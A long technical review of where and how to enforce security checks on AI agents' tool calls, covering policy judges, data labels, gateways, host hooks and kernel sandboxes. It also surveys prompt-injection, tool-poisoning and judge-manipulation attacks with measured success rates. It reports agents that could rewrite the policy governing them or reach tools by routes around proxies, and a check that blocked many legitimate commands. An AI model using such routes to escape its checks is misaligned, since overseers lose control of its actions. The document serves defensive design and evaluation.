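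To decide which flows are appropriate, the design uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. On this theory, a disclosure is proper or improper according to the norms of the setting, and secrecy alone is not the test. A norm specifies the sender's role, the recipient's role, whom the information is about, what type it is, and the condition on which it may pass, such as consent. Tran and colleagues want to compile these norms into a function that an enforcement point runs at every hop. For the afternoon's email, the call might look like this:

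```text
check_flow(sender    = sales assistant,
           recipient = buyer at a customer,
           task      = prepare negotiation notes,
           labels    = {sales team only, untrusted content})
```

A company norm might let the sales assistant send a customer a price when the task is to make an offer. The task here is different, so the check fails. The norm has five parts, but the function takes four arguments. The subject and type of information fit easily into the labels, but a condition such as "with the owner's consent" requires a record of that consent. The paper leaves open how to write such policies precisely.

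The checks run in a sidecar, a program placed beside each agent that intercepts everything the agent sends. A separate control plane writes and distributes the policies but does not decide individual requests. Inside the sidecar, a router sorts requests by type of action, sensitivity of the resource and level of risk. If unambiguous rules can decide a request, the router sends it to an engine that checks permissions, destinations and rate limits. Otherwise, the request goes to a semantic engine, which gathers the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent calls before evaluating it. The sidecar can then allow, change or refuse the request, or refer it to a person.

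The design is sensible because a language model examines only the requests that need interpretation. But it depends on the router identifying those requests correctly. An email to an existing customer looks routine, and if the router sends it only to the fixed rules, nothing checks whether it fits the task.

The architecture is an untested reference design, so its error rates are unknown. Other researchers have tested several of its components.

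### Can an attacker persuade the judge?

Tran and colleagues concede that an attacker may manipulate the context the agent supplies to the semantic engine. Shim and colleagues measured how large the effect of such manipulation can be when a model applies the policy inside the same conversation it is supposed to check.

In one test, a detailed prompt required an agent to verify anyone who requested personal information, ask the data's owner for consent, and wait for the answer. The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items against the kinds of attack the prompt's developers had in mind, but 43.8% to 75.6% against three new ones. The new attacks presented disclosure as ordinary shared work, without any prompt injection, so the model often failed to recognise a request for information and never began the procedure.

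The paper's own defence, FlowSeal, moves that decision into code that intercepts every outbound call and tracks which protected records the agent has read. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model receives those records and the proposed output, but not the conversation, and returns only "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". With FlowSeal in place, the same three attacks leaked 0.5% to 2.3% of items.

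Both the interceptor and the checker were necessary. Against one of the attacks, the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 28.4% without the interceptor, and to 24.9% when the checker approved everything. A checker that blocked everything kept the leak rate at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks.

This is good evidence for isolating the judge, but it does not settle the case of the afternoon's email, because the study excluded prompt injection and the proposed output still comes from an agent that someone may have manipulated. Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An organisation can limit the damage by blocking all transfers of some kinds of data, such as passwords, to outsiders without consulting the judge.

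### Labels and paraphrase

A model rarely copies text exactly. It might turn "We can go down to 41 euros" into "there is room for about a tenth off", and a filter that searches for "41" would miss it. Untrusted content can also influence an action without appearing in it, for example by changing which tool the agent calls.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, ignores the wording of what the model produces. Each output inherits the labels of everything in the model's context, so rephrasing cannot remove a label. Some information can still escape through the agent's choices. If an agent contacts a lawyer only when a file mentions a lawsuit, the contact reveals that the file mentions one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost every outside call after the agent reads confidential data.

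Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that tries to track information by its meaning. It compares the content of an action with what the agent read earlier. If it finds no match, it tests whether the agent would still have taken the action without the suspicious content. They built 400 scenarios, and in 200 of them untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. In their tests, FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

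That comparison probably understates how well FIDES can perform. Forty of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks on which it flagged nothing, which suggests a problem with the setup more than with paraphrase. Its false alarms come partly from labelling everything. NeuroTaint also works from complete logs, including the model's reasoning, after the agent has finished, so an inspector cannot use it to stop a leak, though it can help investigators find one.

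The study does support using a model as a second stage. When the strongest model tested reviewed only the flows NeuroTaint had flagged, it confirmed 179 of the 200 real cases and dismissed all 16 false alarms.

### How much legitimate work do the rules block?

If every output inherits the labels of all the data in an agent's context, one untrusted email can stop the agent from doing anything important for the rest of the session. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context, so this would happen constantly.

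Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Their rules allowed important actions only in a trusted context, with some exceptions, and sent data only to permitted readers. The model was GPT-4o, and these are the completion rates when nobody was attacking:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
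| Ordinary agent with the rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with the rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

By the researchers' own count, 152 prompt injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without rules. None succeeded against either agent with them.

FIDES recovers some of the lost work by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. Suppose a user wants the latest three emails forwarded to a colleague:

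1. The agent calls the tool that reads email.
2. FIDES stores the contents and shows the model only a name, such as `#read_emails_0`.
3. The model calls the messaging tool with that name as an argument.
4. FIDES checks the labels and inserts the contents.

The emails cannot influence the decision to send them, because the planning model never reads them. If the next step depends on their contents, a second model without tools can read them and return a yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to pass on instructions. GPT-4o often handled the stored names badly, which explains much of the poor result on travel. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model of the time, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and current models may do better. But the method has to run in the host, because an inspector on the path receives a call only after the model has read the text.

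FlowSeal's results show a different kind of loss, in which the agent withholds data that its owner would have agreed to share. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, close to the 75.9% of the best alternative, but those tasks required no sensitive data. In a separate test where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal's agent shared only 32.7% of the items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defences. It shared less mainly because it asked for consent less often. An organisation that evaluates such a policy should therefore include authorised disclosures in its tests.

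Some tasks inherently conflict with the rules. Several of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a document and do what it says, such as pay a bill. The user wants the agent to follow instructions from an outside document, but a prompt injection works the same way, so no label can separate the two. A fixed list of payees with a limit for each would allow the regular bills, and a person could confirm the rest.

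## Where should inspection sit, and how well do existing systems work?

A rule that would stop the afternoon's email is useful only if some component receives the call before the tool runs and has the facts the rule depends on. An organisation can put that component in five places:

- at the network edge, where traffic enters and leaves the organisation
- in a gateway that many agents share, or in a sidecar beside each agent
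- in a proxy in front of one MCP server
- in the host's tool-execution path, the code that takes a call from the model and runs it
- in the operating system of the machine where the agent runs

### What each place receives

In *Firewalling the AI era* (Gibson, 2026), Anton Chuvakin, a vice-president of product management at Cisco Security, gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent consults a model, opens the repository, downloads software packages, changes code and runs tests. The table below covers a similar task with two MCP servers added, assuming the network edge can decrypt the agent's traffic.

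| Step | Network edge | MCP gateway | Host's tool path | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a remote model what to do next | The prompt and the reply | Nothing | Any tool call in the reply | An encrypted connection |
| Read the bug ticket through a remote MCP server | The call and the result | The call and the result | The call and the result | An encrypted connection |
| Search the code through a local MCP server | Nothing | Nothing | The call and the result | The files that the server opens |
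| Edit a file with a built-in tool | Nothing | Nothing | The call and the result | The change to the file |
| Download a package from a shell | The download | Nothing | The shell command | The program, its connection and the new files |
| Run the tests | Nothing, unless a test contacts another machine | Nothing | The shell command | Every program, file and connection the tests use |

The gateway receives only the second step, and so would a proxy in front of the ticket server.

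The third step produces no network traffic. As Canale and Soulis describe, the host launches a local MCP server as a subprocess. To call a tool, the host writes a line of JSON to the server's standard input, then reads the answer from its standard output. The operating system copies these bytes between the two programs, so a network inspector cannot read them.

The local server may then contact an outside service, and an inspector could decrypt that request. But the request would be in the service's own format, without the `tools/call` message that caused it.

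Agents also do a lot without MCP. Many hosts have built-in file tools and a shell that can run any program. A script can call a web service's API directly, so the MCP gateway never receives the request. An inspector at the edge might receive it, but would need a parser for that service as well as one for MCP.

Local installations of MCP servers are common. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data from nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8% of developers had at least one installed. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

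An organisation can inspect a local server's messages with a wrapper, which the host launches instead of the server. The wrapper then launches the server and checks each message before passing it on. Popular hosts list their servers in configuration files in the user's profile, so administrators can find the entries and change them. Some hosts also read configuration files inside project folders, which are easier to miss. A wrapper does not inspect calls to the host's built-in tools.

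### The network edge

Inspection at the network edge needs no cooperation from the agent, its host or the employee who installed it. It covers even a forgotten script on an office computer, because the script uses the same internet connection as everything else. Chuvakin argues that the network also provides independent evidence, since it shows which communications took place regardless of what the applications report. The agent can't change the firewall's rules, because only network administrators should be able to log in.

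Chuvakin expects more agent traffic to stay inside companies as they run private models close to their own tools and data. That traffic never reaches the network edge, so Cisco proposes distributing firewalls throughout the internal network. Cisco sells such firewalls, which gives it a commercial interest in the claim that the network is still decisive. The article acknowledges that a firewall "cannot observe actions that never traverse the network" and cannot infer every task from encrypted packets.

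Reading MCP at the edge also requires the organisation to decrypt traffic from many unrelated programs, which causes privacy and compatibility problems. The edge is better suited to the simpler job of blocking connections to outside MCP servers from every machine except the gateway. Such blocking needs no decryption where those servers have their own addresses or readable names.

### A gateway or a sidecar

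A gateway needs little change to the agent, which connects to the gateway's address instead of the server's. DZone's *Part 2* describes a setup in which agentgateway, an open-source proxy, sits between agents built on Goose and MCP servers written in Java. The proxy requires a signed token identifying the caller, applies rules based on the caller's role, and has guardrails against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions. Many other products also sit between agents and servers. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of where MCP defences sit, describes several proxies and gateways that enforce access rules between models and tools.

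The benefits of a shared gateway are clearest when something goes wrong. *WriteGuard*, by Cloudflare's Roe-Meschke and Johnson, describes a hypothetical engineer whose background agents close thousands of bug tickets in an afternoon. Several agents are running across three sessions, and it takes half an hour to find the one with an overly broad prompt. A gateway that logs every call with the agent's identity could shorten that search, and a limit on ticket closures could have stopped the agent much earlier.

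An inspector that receives all of an agent's calls can also check their order. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) proposes a firewall that learns which sequences of calls are normal for an agent with a structured workflow. This approach would be better suited to an agent that processes invoices the same way every day than to a general assistant.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares several enforcement positions but reports no measurements. Agent-side code cannot avoid a gateway if the network sends all tool traffic through it. The gateway does not cover direct web requests, raw database connections, local files or shell commands. It also doesn't receive the user's original request unless the host includes it. Errico recommends sending that request when the session starts, but MCP removed sessions five months after the paper appeared. A host would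 now have to attach the request, or a reference to it, to each call.

Some gateways, such as Deno's Claw Patrol, cover more than MCP, but each extra protocol needs its own parser and rules.

Administrators control a gateway's policy from outside the agent. The main drawbacks are an extra stop for every call and dependence on one system. If a gateway set to fail closed goes down, every agent behind it loses its remote tools. The gateway may also hold credentials for many servers, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

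A sidecar limits an outage to one agent and can handle that agent's other network traffic, but administrators have many more copies to update. It often runs on the same machine as the agent, so it should use a different account from the agent's. Otherwise, an agent with a shell could stop it or edit its rules.

### A proxy in front of the MCP server

The owner of a server often knows little about the agents that call it, especially if they belong to other companies. A proxy in front of the server applies the same rules to all of them. With invented names, its policy might identify each agent by client certificate and list the tools it may call:

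```text
billing-agent:   get_invoice, change_invoice
support-agent:   get_invoice
everyone else:   refuse
```

A proxy in front of a single server only needs to understand that server's tools, so its rules for arguments can be precise. Fortinet's web application firewall is one such proxy, and it checks streamed replies one event at a time. If the server accepts connections only from the proxy, an agent cannot bypass it, no matter how the agent is run.

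This matters most for hosted agents such as ChatGPT, which run on the vendor's machines, where a customer cannot install a gateway, a hook or a kernel monitor. Errico proposes that vendors let customers attach their own policy engine, as they already let customers add tools. Until a vendor offers this, a company can still protect its own MCP servers with a proxy.

A proxy in front of a server never receives the agent's calls to other servers, so it cannot detect that the agent has just read a price file. If a call to the server came through a gateway that terminates TLS, the proxy receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's and may be unable to identify the agent. The server's owner controls the policy and needs a proxy and a set of rules for each server. A company cannot put a proxy in front of a server that another company runs.

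### The host's tool-execution path

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source firewall that works inside the host. A small library patches the software kits that connect programs to language models, without changing the agent's own code. When a model's reply contains a tool call, the library sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate checking service and pauses the agent.

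The service then collects every text string in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and flags the call as suspicious if it has to stop early. Next, it compares the strings with 22 patterns for known techniques, such as SQL injection and requests for password files. Finally, it applies the organisation's own policies. It can allow the call, block it, or hold it for a person.

A check in this position can cover local servers and built-in tools as well as remote calls, and it receives the calls in readable form. Errico adds that it can use the user's request, the full conversation and the agent's memory. No network inspector gets all of that. Aegis makes little use of this context. Its pipeline, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, examines the call and its arguments, so it would give the morning's email and the afternoon's email the same verdict.

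The hook's weakness is that it runs inside the program it supervises. Yuan and colleagues exclude calls that do not pass through their library. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input. Such agents can also install new skills or modify their own code. Torassa (2026), in *La allowlist que igual deja salir el .env*, reports fixing a flaw in a similar firewall that let the agent rewrite the policy governing it. The policy and the hook's configuration therefore belong where the agent's account has no write access.

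Maintenance takes a lot of work too. Each host needs an integration, and a new version of the host may break it. Employees may also install hosts that have no hook.

A hook that judges a shell command by its wording can block a lot of legitimate work. *The layer the agent cannot reach* (2026), a blog post by an AI agent called Foma, relays one user's measurements of a check in the coding agent Claude Code that is meant to keep the agent inside its own copy of a repository. Over three days the check refused 249 commands, and the user found that none of them targeted anything outside the copy. The post gives the refusal rate as 23%, but its total of about 460 calls implies 54%. In one week, 106 blocked calls never succeeded by any route. The check also allowed a command that it would have refused if the command had been written more directly. These figures come from one user, but the problem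 is general because many different commands can have the same effect.

### The operating system

A program has to go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. A control in the kernel therefore applies to built-in tools, local MCP servers, shell scripts and anything else the agent starts. Errico rates the kernel as the hardest position to bypass, since ordinary programs cannot switch off the control without compromising the kernel.

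Several recent tools use eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel. *ActPlane* (2026) uses it to enforce rules about single events and sequences of events, and returns an explanation to the agent so it can try a permitted approach. *Sandlock* (2026) builds a sandbox from other Linux features. It can restrict individual HTTP requests, and it gives the agent a copy-on-write workspace, where changes go to a copy instead of the original files. This solves much of the problem of irreversible writes to local files.

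The kernel has very little information about what an agent's requests mean. If an agent sends one request that reads the `users` table and another that empties it, both appear to the kernel as writes of encrypted bytes to a network connection. *AgentSight* (2025) partly addresses this by using eBPF to capture both system calls and the content of TLS traffic on the machine, but it is only an observation tool. Errico concludes that kernel controls alone cannot determine whether an action fits the user's request, and that they should back up another inspector.

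Machine administrators control these rules, and an agent without administrator rights should not be able to change them. But the organisation has to manage the machine, which rules out hosted agents and most personal laptops. Someone also has to work out which files and programs each agent needs, and a coding agent may need a different set for every project.

### How far outside the agent?

Tran and colleagues defend the network position with the end-to-end argument, a principle of system design that Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark published in 1984. It holds that a function belongs at the endpoints of a connection when only the endpoints can perform it completely and correctly. In a file transfer, for example, the network can check every hop, but only the receiving computer can confirm that the right file is on its disk. Engineers often oversimplify the argument as advice to keep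 networks simple.

Tran and colleagues argue that security checks belong at a choke point outside the agent. Because the agent is the endpoint, the test may at first seem to favour checks inside it. But they say an agent open to manipulation fails the test, because it would be enforcing restrictions on itself.

This is a good argument against relying on the model's own judgement, but a weaker one for putting inspection in the network. "Agent" covers both the model and the host's ordinary code, and a prompt injection that manipulates the model does not change the checks in that code. A hook in the host fails only if the agent can alter or bypass it, which separate accounts and file permissions can prevent. Tran and colleagues also want their sidecar to intercept file access and memory operations. Many of those never cross a network, so part of the sidecar would have to be on the agent's machine.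 For a deletion, the database is the endpoint with the most complete information, which makes its permissions a strong control.

The sidecar design also can't track data after an outside service receives it. Filtering incoming traffic is harder than filtering outgoing traffic because the sidecar would depend on senders for the information it needs, and a malicious sender can withhold or fake it.

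Alcides Fonseca reached a very different conclusion after building Fronteira, an MCP proxy that turns rules written in English into fixed checks and tracks information across servers to stop the lethal trifecta. He wrote that he could "no longer believe in MCP proxies as security boundaries for agents". According to Foma's post, which quotes his October 2026 account, hosts read files, browse the web, control desktop applications and call APIs without going through Fronteira. Hosts also load the list of tools once and reload it only when someone asks, so the proxy could not change the available tools during a conversation.

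For example, Fonseca had the coding agent Codex copy a web server configuration from another application. Codex changed the server's root folder, which exposed the access token for an email service, and spammers used the token to send mail through Fonseca's account. Codex edited the configuration without using MCP, so the proxy received nothing.

But a lower layer might not have helped either. Fonseca had asked Codex to change that configuration, so an operating system rule would probably have allowed the edit. An outbound firewall would not have stopped the leak, because visitors fetched the token from a public server. Checking the finished configuration for exposed secrets would have been more useful than inspection at any of the five positions.

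Chuvakin and Fonseca disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different agents in mind. Chuvakin describes company agents that call internal tools and databases over a network. Fonseca tested powerful hosts on a developer's machine, where many actions are local. A proxy's value therefore depends on what share of the agent's actions use the protocol the proxy can read, and whether the organisation can close the other routes. A gateway is a real boundary if the agent runs in a container with no shell and can connect only to the gateway, but for Codex on an ordinary laptop it is just a convenient log of some of the agent's actions.

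The operating system or the network has to close the other routes. Blockhouse, a beta sandbox that the startup nFOX announced in October 2026, is one attempt to do this. According to Foma's post, the process that runs the model never holds credentials, and all its communication goes through one monitored channel.

### What the tests measured

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks in seven categories, and it blocked all of them. They took the attacks from documented techniques, and Aegis's 22 patterns target the same kinds of technique, so this result is weak evidence that it would block unfamiliar attacks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, the true miss rate could be as high as 6% (with 95% confidence).

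Aegis raised 6 false alarms on 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2% (95% confidence interval, about 0.5% to 2.6%). At that rate, the 9,800 harmless calls a day in the earlier example would produce about 118 false alarms, well below the 294 from the hypothetical classifier. All six came from legitimate SQL queries with `OR` in their conditions, so an agent that mostly queries databases would probably trigger more. The test calls resembled production work but did not come from a live deployment.

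*ActPlane*'s developers tested it on 361 safety tasks, and it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. The rules it is designed to enforce made up 45% of the dataset. It leaves rules about content, such as the quality of the code an agent writes, to other tools.

A test by researchers at three universities is the nearest thing to an independent comparison of gateway products. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, ran seven MCP gateways, including agentgateway and Amazon's AgentCore, on tasks in customer management, finance and travel. Four of the gateways show the model every available tool at once. The other three give it a way to search for the tools it needs. Each figure is an average for one of these groups, with the model GPT-5.4:

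| | Gateways that list every tool | Gateways with tool search |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 9,100 |
| Tokens per turn with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 233,300 | 12,600 |
| Time per task | 20.8 seconds | 30.1 seconds |
| Time per task with 1,500 irrelevant tools added | 64.1 seconds | 38.7 seconds |

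The 150 indirect attacks hid instructions either in tools or in the data that tools returned. Tool search helped almost only against instructions hidden in tools, because the model read fewer malicious tool descriptions. Neither design had a clear advantage against instructions in returned data. A gateway can therefore reduce risk by limiting which tool descriptions the model reads, before any rule blocks a call.

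Three cautions apply to these results. Each gateway ran in its default configuration, without the access rules that an operator would normally add, so Agentgateway's 46.0% success rate for indirect attacks does not show how well its policy engine works. Each gateway was also run only once, and with 150 attacks, the measured attack success rate is uncertain by seven or eight percentage points either way. Finally, a low attack success rate can mean that the agent barely works. With the weaker GPT-5.1, one gateway from the security company Enkrypt AI let only 11.3% of indirect attacks succeed, but the agent completed just 23.3% of its legitimate tasks.

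*MCP-38* (2026), which lists 38 categories of threat to MCP systems, compares five security tools, including two proxies. Each tool covers two to four categories, and because the tools overlap, all five together cover only ten. The comparison does not measure how often a tool catches the threats it covers.

Published figures for computing time are encouraging, although they come from the systems' own developers and measure different things:

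| System | Position | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Host's tool path | 8.3 ms per call (median); 23.1 ms for the slowest 1% or more |
| *ActPlane* | Operating system | 1.9% to 8.4% of a whole run |
| AgentBox, the sandbox by Bühler and colleagues | Operating system, around a local MCP server | About 150 to 400 ms at start-up, then under 1 ms per operation |
| *Sandlock* | Operating system | About 5 ms at start-up |

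Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so a user would hardly notice any of these delays. Waiting for human approval takes far longer, with Aegis pausing the agent for up to five minutes.

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often a commercial firewall or gateway misses a harmful tool call or blocks a harmless one. Buyers have only the vendors' claims for Cisco's firewalls, Fortinet's stream inspection, Cloudflare's WriteGuard (in private beta) and agentgateway's guardrails. A buyer could run a useful test by replaying a week of logged calls with some harmful ones added and counting both kinds of error.

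### Which place for which decision

Some vendors recommend more than one position. *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (Liu, 2026) proposes combining a gateway for policy and logging with sandboxed agents. Liu works for Docker, which sells container software, but the combination makes sense because the sandbox can stop agents from bypassing the gateway. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* likewise argues for enforcement beyond the gateway, at the earliest control point an organisation can trust.

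| Place | Decisions it can enforce reliably | Condition | Decisions to leave to another place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Which outside machines an agent may contact, and whether it can reach MCP servers without the gateway | The agent's machine has no other connection to the internet | Anything about local actions or the purpose of a call |
| Gateway or sidecar | Which agent may call which remote tool, with which arguments and how often | The network or sandbox blocks every other route to those tools | Whether a call fits a request that the host has not passed on |
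| Proxy in front of the MCP server | Which callers may use this server's tools, and with which arguments | The server accepts connections only from the proxy | Anything that depends on what the agent did elsewhere |
| Host's tool-execution path | Whether a call, including a local one, is consistent with the data labels and permissions for the task | The host sends every call to the hook, and the agent cannot change the hook or its policy | What a program will do once it starts |
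| Operating system | Which files, programs and connections the agent and everything it starts may use | The organisation manages the machine, and the agent has no administrator rights | What a permitted request will do on a remote system |
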